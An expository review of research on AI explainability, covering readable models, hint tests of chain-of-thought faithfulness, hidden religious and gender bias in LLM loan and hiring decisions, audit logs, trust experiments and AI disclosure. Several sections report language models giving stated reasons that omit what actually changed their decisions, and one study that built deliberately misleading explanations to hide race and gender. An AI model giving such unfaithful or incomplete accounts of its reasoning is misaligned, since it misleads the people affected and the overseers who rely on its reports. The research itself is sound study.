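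A readable model can also mislead people about the world. It shows how it reached a decision, but an equally accurate model might have reached the same decision differently. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) reports 93,510 comparisons between models on 24 datasets. Linear models and models built from decision trees gave systematically different importance to the inputs, even when their predictions were identical. A loan applicant who reads that income counted most therefore learns something about the bank's model, but not necessarily about why borrowers default.

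This second objection applies at least as much to complex models, so it is no reason to prefer them. For a loan decision based on a table of facts, a bank should at least build a readable model and measure how much accuracy it would lose by using it.

### Reasons written by language models

A system built on a language model can give reasons for a decision both in a chain of thought, which is reasoning it writes before its answer, and in the answer itself. Either may leave out something that influenced the decision, even if it reads like a record of how the model decided.

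Researchers usually test this by adding something to a question that shouldn't affect the answer:

1. They ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. They ask again with a hint, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is D".
3. They keep only the cases in which the model changes its answer to the one in the hint.
4. They check, usually with another language model, whether the reasoning acknowledges the hint.

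Turpin and colleagues introduced this approach in 2023. Models of that period, such as GPT-3.5, gave other reasons for their answers and didn't mention the hints (Chua and Evans, 2025, *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*).

Later tests examined reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. The table shows how often models acknowledged a hint that had changed their answer. The figures for Chen and colleagues come from *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026).

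| Test | DeepSeek-R1 | Other models |
|---|---|---|
| Chua and Evans, January 2025 (professor hint) | 59% | 7% for DeepSeek's non-reasoning model |
| Chen and colleagues, 2025 | 39% | 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
| Young, March 2026 | 74.8% | 39.7% to 89.9% across all 12 models tested |

Reasoning models clearly do better than the earlier ones, but the three results for DeepSeek-R1 show how much the rate depends on the test. Young used more explicit hints than Chen and colleagues and may have tested a different version of the model. The rate also depends on the method of checking. Young's main method counted 69.7% of all cases as faithful, while a second method counted 82.6% of the same cases.

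People who receive a decision may see only the final answer. Young searched for words related to the hint and found them in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only about 28.6% of the answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model, the figures were 93% and 0%. A keyword search is imprecise, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

Developers can also use a language model to put another model's SHAP values into words. Pratama and Tseng gave a small language model the four main factors in a credit decision and whether each raised or lowered the risk. In one case they checked, the model reversed the direction of three of the four factors. Banks should therefore check the finished text against the numbers, although one case from a small model doesn't show how often such errors happen.

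### Hiring and loan decisions

*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) adapted the test from quiz questions to decisions about hiring, loans and university admissions. The researchers used a language model to list facts that might influence decisions, and then to write pairs of applications that differed in only one of those facts. Seven other models decided on each application. The researchers flagged a fact if it shifted a model's decisions in one direction more than chance would explain, and if the model cited it as a reason in no more than 30% of the pairs that received different decisions.

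Two loan applications differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. Claude Sonnet 4 refused one and approved the other. The stated reason for the refusal was that the debt was too high relative to income, and the stated reason for the approval was that the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same debt. Both reasons referred to real facts in the application, but neither explained why the decisions differed. Over 2,500 applications, the model approved people from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and its explanations cited religion in only 12.4% of the pairs with different decisions.

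Five of the seven models favoured women in loan decisions by 1.5 to 2.8 percentage points, and their output usually did not mention this preference. Gemma 3 27B approved applicants 4.8 percentage points more often when they seemed proficient in English.

*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) found a similar pattern in hiring. Claude 4 Sonnet's interview rates were 10 to 11 percentage points higher for black candidates than for white ones, and for women than for men. For 63 CVs, changing the candidate's apparent race or sex changed the decision, but neither appeared in the model's reasoning.

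Some of these decisions may have changed by chance, in which case there was no influence to mention. Chua and Evans found that models change 1% to 5% of their answers by chance. But chance can't explain a consistent shift in one direction. Also, the loan applications were synthetic, and some of the facts that Arcuschin and colleagues flagged could be legitimate grounds for a decision.

Reading a model's reasoning is a poor way to check it for discrimination. *Do Biased Models Have Biased Thoughts?* (Rajwal, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied five models and found that bias in their reasoning was not highly correlated with bias in their output. If a model gives a neutral reason for rejecting a candidate, neither she nor the employer can conclude from it that her sex made no difference.

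### Incomplete reasons and false ones

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) object that hint tests confuse incomplete explanations with unfaithful ones, since any short account of a large computation has to leave things out. When a small model, Gemma 3 4B, answered the same question 16 times, the chance that it acknowledged the professor's opinion given as a hint at least once rose to almost 90%. Two other models stayed below 50%, and extra attempts made little difference with less obvious hints. In some cases where the reasoning didn't mention the hint, replacing that reasoning with three dots changed the answer, so the reasoning had contributed to it.

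This is a fair objection to calling all such reasoning a made-up justification, but it does little to help the loan applicant, because she receives one explanation rather than 16, and it may omit the fact that decided her case.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested whether a model's explanations help others to predict what it will do. An observer saw a model's decision about, for example, one patient's risk of heart disease, and predicted its decision about a similar patient, with and without the explanation. The researchers calculated how much of the possible improvement the explanation achieved:

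$$\text{gain}=\frac{A_{\text{with}}-A_{\text{without}}}{1-A_{\text{without}}}$$

If explanations raised the observers' share of correct predictions from 70% to 79%, the gain would be 30%, because wrong predictions would fall by 30%, from 30% to 21% of the total. Across 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, gains ranged from 11% to 37%. A model's own explanations helped more than explanations written by other models. But 5% to 15% of the models' own explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five observers predicted wrongly after reading them. The observers were language models, so the study doesn't show how much a person would learn from the explanations.

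These results are compatible with the hidden influence of religion on loan decisions. A shift of 3.7 points changes few decisions, so an explanation that omits religion can still predict most of them. A model's stated reasons may therefore help predict what it usually does but reveal little about small, unlawful influences.

### Stated reasons and logs

A log records what a system did, such as which documents it retrieved, which tools it used, what they returned and which version of the model made the decision. Ordinary software can record these events as they happen, so a log doesn't depend on the model's description of what it did. Some developers of multi-agent systems want searchable logs.

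If a bank's system gives three missed payments as the reason for refusing an applicant, its log can show whether it retrieved her payment record and what the record contained. If it never retrieved a record, the stated reason is false. If it retrieved somebody else's, the applicant has found the error. But the log can't show which of the retrieved facts changed the decision, since a system may retrieve ten documents and be influenced by only one.

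A stated reason suggests which fact mattered and commits the bank to a claim that the applicant can dispute, but it may leave out material that the log would contain. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models information about a user's preferences, such as emails that revealed political views. The same text appeared either in the user's message or as the result of a search by the system. When their answers followed the user's preferences, all 15 models were less likely to say they had adapted them if the information came from a search, by 8 to 77 percentage points.

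To find out whether the missed payments changed the decision, the bank or a regulator has to run the application again without them. A log helps by preserving the original inputs and the model version. With a language model, one rerun may not be enough, because the same input can produce different answers and reasons, as *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out.

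## Whether transparency increases trust

Many developers expect people to trust a system more once they understand it. Truong, Puranam and Tsetlin (2025), in *Why Trust in AI May Be Inevitable*, find the same assumption throughout research on explanation, which they summarize as "we trust what we understand". For transparency to increase trust in this way, it must first help people understand the system, which an unclear or false explanation doesn't do. Even a perfect explanation can fail to increase trust, because people may learn something that gives them good reason to doubt the system.

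Researchers usually test whether transparency increases trust by asking people how much they trust a system with and without an explanation. This measures the trust people report, not whether they rely on the system or whether it deserves their trust.

### An art recommender

One of the first careful tests, published in 2008, used a program that recommends artworks from the Rijksmuseum in Amsterdam. Participants rated artworks and then chose six for a short talk about their taste. One group of 22 saw only the recommendations. A second group of 19 could click "why?" to see what a recommended work had in common with works they had liked, such as the artist or theme. A third group, also of 19, saw the program's confidence rating, as a percentage, that the work would interest them.

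People with the "why?" link understood the program better and included more of its recommendations in their six choices (a median of two instead of one). Their median trust was 4.7 on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 4.2 for people who saw only the recommendations, but this difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.22). Trust was no higher in the group that saw percentages. About half of the participants, with or without the "why?" link, agreed to let the program pick out three more artworks, from which they could choose a free print.

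The link therefore seems to have made individual recommendations more acceptable without clearly changing what people thought of the program. But the researchers left out anyone in the "why?" group who hadn't clicked the link, so the remaining 19 may have been unusually interested in how the program worked. The groups were also too small to rule out a moderate effect on trust.

### Peer grading

In *How Much Information?* (2016), Kizilcec studied a decision that mattered more to the people it affected. The idea for the study came from a university class in which some teaching assistants graded more harshly than others. The students calmed down when the instructor promised a statistical correction, but became upset again when they saw their original and adjusted grades side by side.

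The experiment took place in an online course where learners graded each other's essays and the grades counted towards a certificate. An algorithm adjusted each grade for the graders' bias and accuracy. Kizilcec randomly assigned 103 learners to see their grade with one of three amounts of information. Learners counted as disappointed if they had given themselves a grade more than two points higher than the one they received. The table shows the learners' average trust on a scale from 0 to 6.

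| What learners saw | Grade about as expected | Grade lower than expected |
|---|---|---|
| The grade only | 4.18 | 3.02 |
| The grade and a description of the adjustment | 3.70 | 3.72 |
| The same, plus each peer's grade and how it was adjusted | 3.89 | 2.77 |

The amount of information made no detectable difference to trust overall (p = 0.42). But when learners saw only their grade, disappointed learners trusted the system much less than satisfied ones. The two groups trusted it about as much as each other when they also read how the system had adjusted the grade, but the gap returned when they saw the individual grades as well.

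Kizilcec's explanation is that people can accept an unwelcome result if they think the procedure was fair. Extra detail may then confuse them or draw their attention back to the result. Learners did say they understood the system less well with the most detail than with the middle amount.

The description of the adjustment was also good news for learners, because it showed that the system corrected for harsh graders. An equally open description of a system without this correction would probably have reassured nobody.

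The narrower gap is less impressive than it first appears, because only part of the change came from higher trust among disappointed learners. Their trust was 0.70 points higher with the description, while trust among satisfied learners was 0.48 points lower. Kizilcec treats satisfied learners as unaffected, and their lower figure may be due to chance, since the published statistics imply that most of these averages come from only 15 to 20 people. But a later series of experiments found a similar pattern.

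### An emotion meter

In *I had a solid theory before but it's falling apart*, Springer and Whittaker (2018) built the E-meter, a program that rates how positive or negative a piece of writing is. They asked 41 people to write at least 100 words about a recent emotional experience. Everyone saw a dial that moved as they typed. Some also saw each word highlighted in a colour that showed how it affected the rating. This highlighting revealed nearly everything about how the program worked.

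Participants then rated their own writing and the meter's reading of it from 1 (strongly negative) to 7 (strongly positive), and said how accurate they thought the meter was, also from 1 to 7. Springer and Whittaker, in *What Are You Hiding?* (2018), a shorter report on the same experiment, summarise the results with a regression:

$$\text{perceived accuracy}=6.99-1.74V-1.41T+1.06VT$$

V is the gap between the participant's own rating and the meter's, and T is 1 for people who saw the highlighted words and 0 for everyone else. The formula gives these predictions:

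| Gap between user and meter | Dial only | Dial and highlighted words |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| 1 | 5.3 | 4.9 |
| 2 | 3.5 | 4.2 |
| 3 | 1.8 | 3.5 |

Highlighting made the meter seem less accurate to users when its reading agreed with their own, and more accurate when the two differed by more than about 1.3 points. People who agreed with the overall reading began to notice mistakes in individual words. One had written "I was not thrilled" and saw that the meter had counted "thrilled" as very positive. People who thought the reading was wrong could at least see from the highlighting that the program was doing something sensible. In separate interviews, someone who had written about a best friend's arrest worked out that the words "my best friend" had raised the rating.

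The experiment measured perceived accuracy, a belief that contributes to trust. In *Progressive Disclosure* (2018), Springer and Whittaker asked 74 people who used both versions about trust directly. Beforehand, participants expected the highlighted version to be slightly more accurate (4.57 against 4.24). Afterwards, exactly half preferred each version, and their stated trust in the two did not differ. Developers who ask people in advance whether they would trust a more transparent system may therefore get an answer that changes once people have used it.

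Some of the trust that highlighting removed was undeserved. Both versions used the same model, which judged words one at a time and was wrong by about 16 points out of 100 on average. Yet about nine of the 37 people who preferred the version without highlighting said it took the context of their writing into account, an ability they had imagined because that version didn't show how the model judged each word.

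But people can also lose trust for a bad reason. Some objected that the meter treated the word "I" as slightly negative, although psychologists have linked frequent use of "I" to low mood. Similarly, an applicant might come to distrust a sound credit model because one of its inputs looks odd.

### The pooled evidence

Small experiments like these can easily miss a modest effect. Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated With Explainability in AI?*, combined 90 studies and found an average correlation of 0.196 between a system's explainability and people's trust in it. They call this moderate, though by a common rule of thumb 0.1 is small and 0.3 is medium.

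A correlation of 0.196 means that differences in explainability account for just under 4% of the variation in trust. In an experiment with two equal groups, one with explanations and one without, it would correspond to this difference between their averages, measured in standard deviations:

$$d=\frac{2r}{\sqrt{1-r^2}}=\frac{0.392}{0.981}\approx 0.40$$

If a bank gave half its applicants an explanation and then picked one person at random from each half, the person who got the explanation would report more trust about 61% of the time. If explanations had no effect on trust, this would happen 50% of the time.

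With groups of 22 and 19, the art recommender study had only about a one in three chance of detecting an effect of 0.40. Its failure to find a clear increase in trust is therefore quite compatible with the pooled result.

Results vary widely around the average. Atf and Lewis estimate that 78% of this variation reflects real differences between studies rather than chance. They estimate that the true correlations have a variance of 0.009 (a standard deviation of about 0.095), which implies that most lie between almost zero and a little under 0.4. A developer who adds an explanation could therefore reasonably expect anything from no change in trust to about twice the average effect.

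Atf and Lewis don't compare medicine, finance and other fields, so their analysis can't show whether explanations matter more in some fields than in others. They also don't separate experiments from surveys. In a survey, people who already trust a system may rate everything about it highly, including its explanations, which would produce a positive correlation even if explanations had no effect. The pooled figure is good evidence that explanations and trust tend to go together, but weaker evidence that adding an explanation would increase trust.

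### Clinicians

Rosenbacke's (2024) review, *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust in AI*, screened 778 articles published by March 2023 and found ten that measured how explanations affected practising clinicians' trust. Five reported an increase, three reported no effect, and in two the effect depended on the explanation.

Counting the positive studies makes the evidence look stronger than it is. One of the five surveyed 295 doctors in Taiwan, who were more inclined to trust AI if they found its results explainable. In another, 70% of pathologists agreed that explanations had increased their trust. A third didn't clearly report how many clinicians took part or how it measured trust. These studies show that clinicians like explanations and believe explanations increase their trust, but people don't always know what changed their minds.

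In the largest study to show clinicians the same kind of advice with and without explanations, 223 doctors reviewed X-rays. Marking the image to explain the advice made no meaningful difference to the doctors' confidence in their own diagnosis. However, that confidence isn't the same as trust in the system, since a doctor might feel sure because the system was obviously wrong. Another study that found no effect had only two participants.

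Rosenbacke rated the risk of bias as moderate or higher in all ten studies. Together, they support little more than the claim that some explanations increase some clinicians' trust. The two studies with varied results give more insight into why only some do. Doctors and pharmacists in those studies sometimes skipped explanations because they were long, repeated what they already knew or delayed a decision. An unread explanation can't affect trust as its designers intended, although its presence might still make a system look more thorough.

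### Understanding and the feeling of understanding

Trust increased more clearly in recent experiments. In *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025), people worked with a program that searches for the best settings for a task by trial and error. Explanations given as pictures, rules or ordinary language all raised the total score on a trust questionnaire.

On the questionnaire, scores rose for the program's reliability, but also for familiarity and people's general tendency to trust machines, neither of which an explanation ought to change. Surprisingly, the score for how understandable and predictable the program seemed didn't consistently rise. Part of the increase may reflect more time spent with the program.

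*Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) tested the link between understanding and trust more directly. Participants saw charts that explained an AI system's decisions, with and without a written explanation by a language model. The written explanation raised average stated trust by 0.255 points. The researchers estimated that nearly all of this increase (0.239 points) came with a greater feeling of understanding. The remaining 0.016 points could easily be due to chance.

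In the art recommender experiment, people who felt they understood the program also tended to trust it more. This is limited evidence that people trust what they understand, because participants rated their own understanding. When the researchers assessed 21 participants' actual understanding in interviews, they found almost no correlation (0.005) with how well the participants thought they understood the program. With so few people, they could have missed a moderate relationship, but the result is a reason not to treat perceived understanding as actual understanding.

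People tend to trust what they feel they understand. A fluent but false explanation of why a loan was refused might give them that feeling as well as a true one would.

Truong and colleagues go further and argue that people often have to trust a system because nobody can explain it to them in the time available. In their mathematical model, the explainer knows a number of concepts, some of which the listener also knows. The explainer tries one concept after another until one is familiar to the listener and can serve as a starting point. On average, this takes

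$$\frac{N_R}{N_K+1}$$

attempts, where N_R is the number of concepts the explainer knows and N_K is the number they share. If a developer knows 100 relevant concepts and shares only one with a loan applicant, finding it takes 50 attempts on average. If they share nine, it takes ten. Either person may sensibly give up first, even if both are honest and want the explanation to succeed.

The model shows why a short meeting may not be long enough for an explanation, but it probably exaggerates the difficulty. It assumes that the explainer has no idea which concepts the listener knows. A developer who starts by asking what the applicant already understands about credit would need far fewer attempts.

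### Admitting the use of AI

Disclosure may affect trust differently from explanation, because it can tell people that AI was used without giving them a reason to approve. According to the news site Verdict, Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann of the University of Arizona ran 13 experiments with more than 5,000 people for *The Transparency Dilemma* (2025) and found that disclosing AI use reduced trust in almost every situation.

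The University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* gives three examples of disclosure reducing trust. Students trusted a professor 16% less when they learned that the professor had used AI for grading. Investors trusted a firm 18% less when its advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted a graphic designer 20% less after a similar disclosure. The effect also appeared among people who often used AI themselves.

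These experiments measured trust in the person or firm that used AI rather than trust in the AI. In *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* (2026), Schilke and Reimann offer an explanation based on what people expect of human work. In their example, a human resources manager tells her team she used ChatGPT to shortlist candidates. Colleagues may find this unusual, think she is avoiding effort, and doubt that the shortlist reflects her own judgement. In an experiment with written scenarios, disclosure lowered people's ratings on all three points and ultimately their trust, and a second experiment confirmed the pattern.

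The penalty might be smaller for a bank's credit model, because lenders have used statistical scoring for decades and few applicants expect a loan officer to judge them by personal insight alone. An applicant who did expect this could react much as the manager's colleagues did if she learned that the officer had accepted a score without reading her file.

In another article from the University of Arizona, Schilke and Reimann write that people lose even more trust in someone whose use of AI comes out later than in someone who discloses it. A bank that cares only about trust should therefore disclose only if it is likely enough to be found out. Suppose disclosure lowers trust by 16 points and exposure lowers it by 24. The bank would then lose less trust on average by staying silent, unless the chance of exposure was above two-thirds. Many applicants never find out that a model scored them,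 so a bank could easily conclude that it should say nothing. This is an argument for making disclosure compulsory, since the organisations least likely to be caught have the weakest reason to disclose voluntarily.

The main response to these findings comes from research on journalism. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026) compared news articles that had no disclosure of AI use, a one-line disclosure or a detailed one. Only the detailed disclosure lowered readers' trust, as measured by a questionnaire, and their willingness to subscribe. Readers checked the sources more often when an article had a disclosure, and most often when it was detailed.

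About two-thirds of the readers still preferred the detailed version, and most of those who preferred one line wanted to be able to open the details if they needed them. People may want to know exactly how a newspaper used AI because the answer could give them a reason to trust an article less and check it more carefully. A publisher that judged disclosure only by its effect on trust would drop the version most readers preferred.

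Schilke and Reimann also say that the penalty may fade as AI becomes more common and reliable. It should shrink as more people use AI if it comes from a sense that doing so is unusual, but it could last much longer if it comes from the belief that AI users make less effort.

### When trust rises and when it falls

The explanation for the mixed results with the best experimental support is that the effect of transparency depends on what people expected. In both the grading and emotion-meter experiments, some transparency helped people who thought their result was wrong, but may have had no effect or a harmful one on those who agreed with theirs.

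Springer and Whittaker point out that transparency could make an accurate system look worse and an inaccurate one look better, which is a problem for developers who want to increase trust. A very accurate system rarely surprises its users, so explanations mostly give them a chance to find fault. Explanations may soften users' reactions to a poor system, which surprises them often. A change in average trust is therefore a bad guide to whether an explanation has informed anyone.

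Kizilcec and Springer and Whittaker all suggest that systems could explain more when a result violates someone's expectations. For a bank, this roughly matches the US rule that lenders must give reasons when they refuse credit. But expectations are a poor way to decide who deserves an explanation. An applicant who has been refused many times because somebody else's missed payments are on her record may expect another refusal. Such a system might then explain less to her, although she is among the people with most to gain from seeing her record.

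Evidence from several settings suggests that people can be given too much detail. In peer grading, the excess detail was the individual grades, and in news it was a longer account of how journalists had used AI. In *Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems* (2025), participants played a game about loan approvals and preferred short explanations they could act on. Long passages of text or numbers tired and confused them. The effect of each type of explanation also varied with users' expertise, so no single length is likely to suit both an applicant and a loan officer.

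Stakes probably matter too, but no experiment described here isolates their effect. A bad art recommendation does a museum visitor little harm, while a bad grade can keep a learner from earning a certificate, but the two experiments also differed in almost every other way. *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'* (Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues, 2018) compared imagined decisions that included a refused loan, a missed promotion and a frozen bank account. Participants judged whether the decisions were just, which is related to trust but not the same. When each participant saw only one style of explanation, differences between the cases hid any effect of the style. The style mattered mainly to people who saw several and could compare them.

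In some experiments, such as *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, the same people rate a system with and without an explanation. These experiments may find a larger effect than a bank would, because a real applicant sees only one explanation and has nothing to compare it with. The comparison draws participants' attention to the explanation and may let them guess the answer the researchers hope for.

Trust in the organisation behind a system could matter more than anything in the explanation. Atf and Lewis describe a case in Vienna where people's trust depended on who had built the tool, and people affected by automated decisions have said the same in interviews. An applicant who thinks the bank is honest may read "missed payments lowered your score" as a helpful reason, while one who thinks it discriminates may read it as an excuse. Researchers could test this by giving people identical explanations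 from lenders they trust to different degrees. Without such tests, a bank can't assume that an explanation that worked for a popular lender will work for one with a bad reputation.

Some of the disagreement comes from what researchers count as trust. Kizilcec averaged the answers to four questions, about fairness, accuracy, trust in the other graders and how well learners understood their grade. An explanation that confused people would therefore lower the trust score even if they trusted the system as much as before. Other researchers measured perceived accuracy, doctors' confidence in themselves or trust in the people who use AI.

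## Whether transparency helps people judge when to rely on a system

Increasing users' trust is the wrong goal if a system performs poorly. A loan officer who trusts a bad credit model catches fewer of its mistakes, and those mistakes harm applicants. People who think well of AI may be especially likely to rely on it too much, according to research cited in *Critical or Compliant?* (2025). Many researchers therefore judge transparency by whether it helps people rely on a system appropriately, even if their trust falls.

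But refusing to use a good system also does harm. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) compared earlier experiments in which people made decisions with the help of a model and explanations of its answers. People made better decisions with this help, but the model alone was more accurate still. In one experiment, people identified fake hotel reviews correctly 51% of the time on their own and 75% of the time with help, while the model alone was correct 87% of the time. Persuading these people to accept more of the model's answers would probably have made them more accurate, whether or not they understood the reasons for those answers.

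Poor explanations can discourage people from relying on a good system. Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019) found in *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust* that people underestimated an image classifier's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to them.

Much of this disagreement depends on what the human can add. If a credit model is better than the loan officer in every kind of case, the officer should accept all its answers, and explanations can't improve the decisions further. If the officer sometimes knows something the model doesn't, such as that an applicant was in hospital, the quality of the decisions depends heavily on which answers the officer overrides.

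### One hundred yes-or-no cases

In a hypothetical example, a system advises a user on 100 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a borrower will repay, and answers 80 correctly. The user either accepts the system's answer or chooses the opposite, so rejecting a wrong answer always gives the correct decision.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted (of 80) | 60 | 68 |
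| Wrong answers accepted (of 20) | 8 | 16 |
| All answers accepted (of 100) | 68 | 84 |
| Correct decisions | 60 + 12 = 72 | 68 + 4 = 72 |

With explanations, the user accepts 84 answers instead of 68 but is no more accurate, because they accept eight more right answers and eight more wrong ones. A developer who measured only acceptance would wrongly conclude that the explanations had helped.

With explanations, the user is much worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. The user accepts 85% of the right answers and 80% of the wrong ones, compared with 75% and 40% without explanations. Accuracy alone would not show this change, so researchers should report both acceptance rates.

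If the system is right in a share p of cases, and the user accepts a share a of its right answers and a share b of its wrong ones, then:

$$\text{accuracy}=p\,a+(1-p)(1-b)$$

An explanation that only persuades people makes them accept more of the system's right answers (a) and more of its wrong ones (b). Whether this helps depends on how often the system is right (p). With the acceptance rates from the example, explanations would raise the user's accuracy from about 74% to 82% if the system were right 95% of the time, but lower it from 69% to 59% if the system were right only 60% of the time. Even in the original example, a user who accepted every answer would make 80 correct decisions instead of 72.

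Acceptance doesn't prove that the system influenced anyone, because people might have reached the same answer alone. Researchers can check by asking for an answer both before and after people see the advice. For numerical estimates, they often calculate the weight of advice:

$$\text{weight of advice}=\frac{|u_2-u_1|}{|m-u_1|}$$

Here u₁ is the person's first estimate, m is the model's estimate and u₂ is the person's final estimate. Someone who first values an apartment at $1 million, sees a model's estimate of $1.4 million and settles on $1.2 million gives the advice a weight of 0.5.

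Researchers sometimes use an easier test, asking people to predict an AI's answer from its explanation, but Buçinca, Lin, Gajos and Glassman (2020) found that the results did not predict how explanations would affect real decisions. A bank would struggle to measure appropriate reliance because it never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. Experiments avoid this problem by using cases with known answers.

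### Readable models and unusual apartments

Researchers published the best-known experiments between 2018 and 2021, before chatbots were in wide use, and tested fairly simple models or simulated ones.

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018), the largest study, included four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated apartment prices in New York. They had help from a model that multiplied facts about each apartment by fixed amounts and added up the results. Some participants saw this formula, and others saw only the model's estimate. The researchers also varied whether the model used two facts or eight. On ordinary apartments, all versions gave the same estimates, so only the presentation differed.

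In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the two-fact formula best predicted the model's estimates. They also reported slightly more confidence in the model than people who saw only the estimates of the eight-fact version, but they followed it no more closely. On ordinary apartments, people would have been more accurate on average if they had copied the model.

The researchers then showed participants an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so its estimate was far too high. People who saw the formula corrected the estimate less than people who didn't. A second experiment, with 750 people and prices closer to the US average, had the same result.

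Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that the numbers in the formula distracted people from the apartment itself. The finding is evidence against assuming that users of a readable model will notice its mistakes, but weaker evidence against readable models in general. The researchers knew what kind of apartment to invent because they had found the model's weakness by reading its formula. A readable model may therefore help an auditor with time to study it more than a loan officer deciding one case after another.

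### Explanations that persuade

Bansal and colleagues ran experiments with 1,626 people, who either judged whether beer or book reviews were positive or answered questions from a law school admission test. The researchers chose cases on which the model was about as accurate as people, at 84% for reviews and 65% for the admission test. People who judged reviews earned a small sum for every correct answer and a bonus for scoring above 90%, which they couldn't do just by copying the model.

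On beer reviews, people were right 82% of the time on their own and 89% when they saw the model's answer and its confidence. They were right 88% of the time when the model also highlighted the words that most influenced its answer. Adding explanations did not significantly improve accuracy over showing only the answer and confidence in any of the three tasks.

For beer reviews and the admission test, explaining the model's chosen answer helped people when the model was right and hurt them when it was wrong. For book reviews, however, people did about 5% better with an explanation when the model was wrong. Most people could spot those mistakes unaided, so they may have learned to be wary of the model. Explanations written by one of the researchers did no better than those generated by software, which suggests that the quality of the explanations was not the main problem.

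Even an explanation with almost no content may persuade people. *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Eiband, Buschek and colleagues, 2019) reports a study in which 30 people used a diet app to choose meals for an imaginary mother who disliked salad. The app recommended salad for lunch. Ten people saw no explanations, ten saw real ones, and ten saw "placebic" ones such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm."

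Nobody in the group without explanations chose the salad, compared with four people in each of the other groups. Stated trust was also similar with real and placebic explanations, and mostly lower without any. But with only ten people per group, a difference between none and four would arise by chance about 9% of the time. The placebic explanations also weren't completely empty, because one told people they would get the best result by following the recommendation. And choosing the salad may not have been a mistake, since the mother wanted to lose weight.

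Later results are mixed. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) describes one study in which placebic explanations made people agree with an AI classifier much more often, and another in which they increased trust only when people thought a human had written them. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues gave people plausible but unfaithful explanations of an AI's predictions about which Eurovision songs had won. Fewer of these people followed the AI, and participants tended to go with their own intuition. Empty or false explanations may influence people less on subjects where they already have opinions.

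A misleading explanation can do more damage if it hides something that would have made people reject the system. In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) built a model that used race and gender to predict which defendants would flee or reoffend if released on bail. They then built explanations that matched the model's predictions at least 97% of the time, and asked 41 law students whether they trusted the model enough to deploy it.

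| What the students saw | Would trust the model |
|---|---|
| The model itself, including race and gender | 9.1% |
| An explanation with race, gender and relevant criminal history | 10% |
| An explanation with none of these | 70% |
| An explanation with relevant criminal history but not race or gender | 88% |

The groups reached opposite conclusions about the same model, and although each had only about ten students, the differences are too large to be plausibly due to chance. The students were deciding whether to adopt the model rather than judging individual cases, so the experiment doesn't show how often a judge would follow its advice. Obaidi and colleagues describe a study by Sadeghi and others in which 162 people made predictions with the help of an unreliable system. Those who saw misleading explanations trusted the system more and stayed closer to its output than those who saw only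 its predictions.

### The University of Bamberg meta-analysis

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026), a meta-analysis from the University of Bamberg, combined 33 studies in which people chose between fixed options. One comparison, with 4,589 participants, was between people given AI advice with explanations and people who decided unaided. The other, with 7,706 participants, was between AI advice with and without explanations.

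| Advice with explanations compared with | Average gain in accuracy (standard deviations) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided decisions | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| AI advice alone | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |

The larger gain therefore comes mostly from the advice. A gain of 0.09 means that a randomly chosen person given advice with explanations would be more accurate than one given advice alone about 52.5% of the time, compared with 50% if explanations made no difference. Atf and Lewis's pooled result for stated trust corresponds to a gain of about 0.40, so explanations may raise stated trust much more than accuracy, although the two analyses cover different studies.

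Even the small gain may be an overestimate. Compared with AI advice alone, explanations had an average effect of 0.05 in studies at low risk of bias, 0.11 in those with some concerns and 0.28 in those at high risk. Common problems included unclear methods of assigning people to groups and the exclusion of participants after the experiment had begun. Without the high-risk studies, the average falls to 0.07 and is no longer statistically significant. The larger gain over unaided decisions didn't show this pattern, so it is less likely to come from weak methods.

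The type of explanation made no clear difference. Feature attributions had an average effect of 0.11, examples 0.07 and counterfactuals −0.02, but the gaps between them could easily be due to chance. Haag points out that an explanation suited to one task may hinder people in another.

The meta-analysis measured overall accuracy, not how often people accepted right and wrong answers. An average gain near zero could therefore mean that explanations had little effect, or that they made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers. Some of the studies also showed the AI's confidence to the comparison group, which would make explanations look less useful than if that group had seen only the AI's answer. The meta-analysis is strong evidence against expecting much from adding explanations by default, but it can't rule out large benefits from a particular design.

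### Explanations from language models

Language models can write a fluent explanation for almost any answer, right or wrong. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), people judged a model's answers with no way to check them. Some saw the model's reasoning, some saw a summary of it, and some saw an explanation written after the answer. The reasoning and the explanations written afterward made people more likely to accept the answers, whether or not they were correct.

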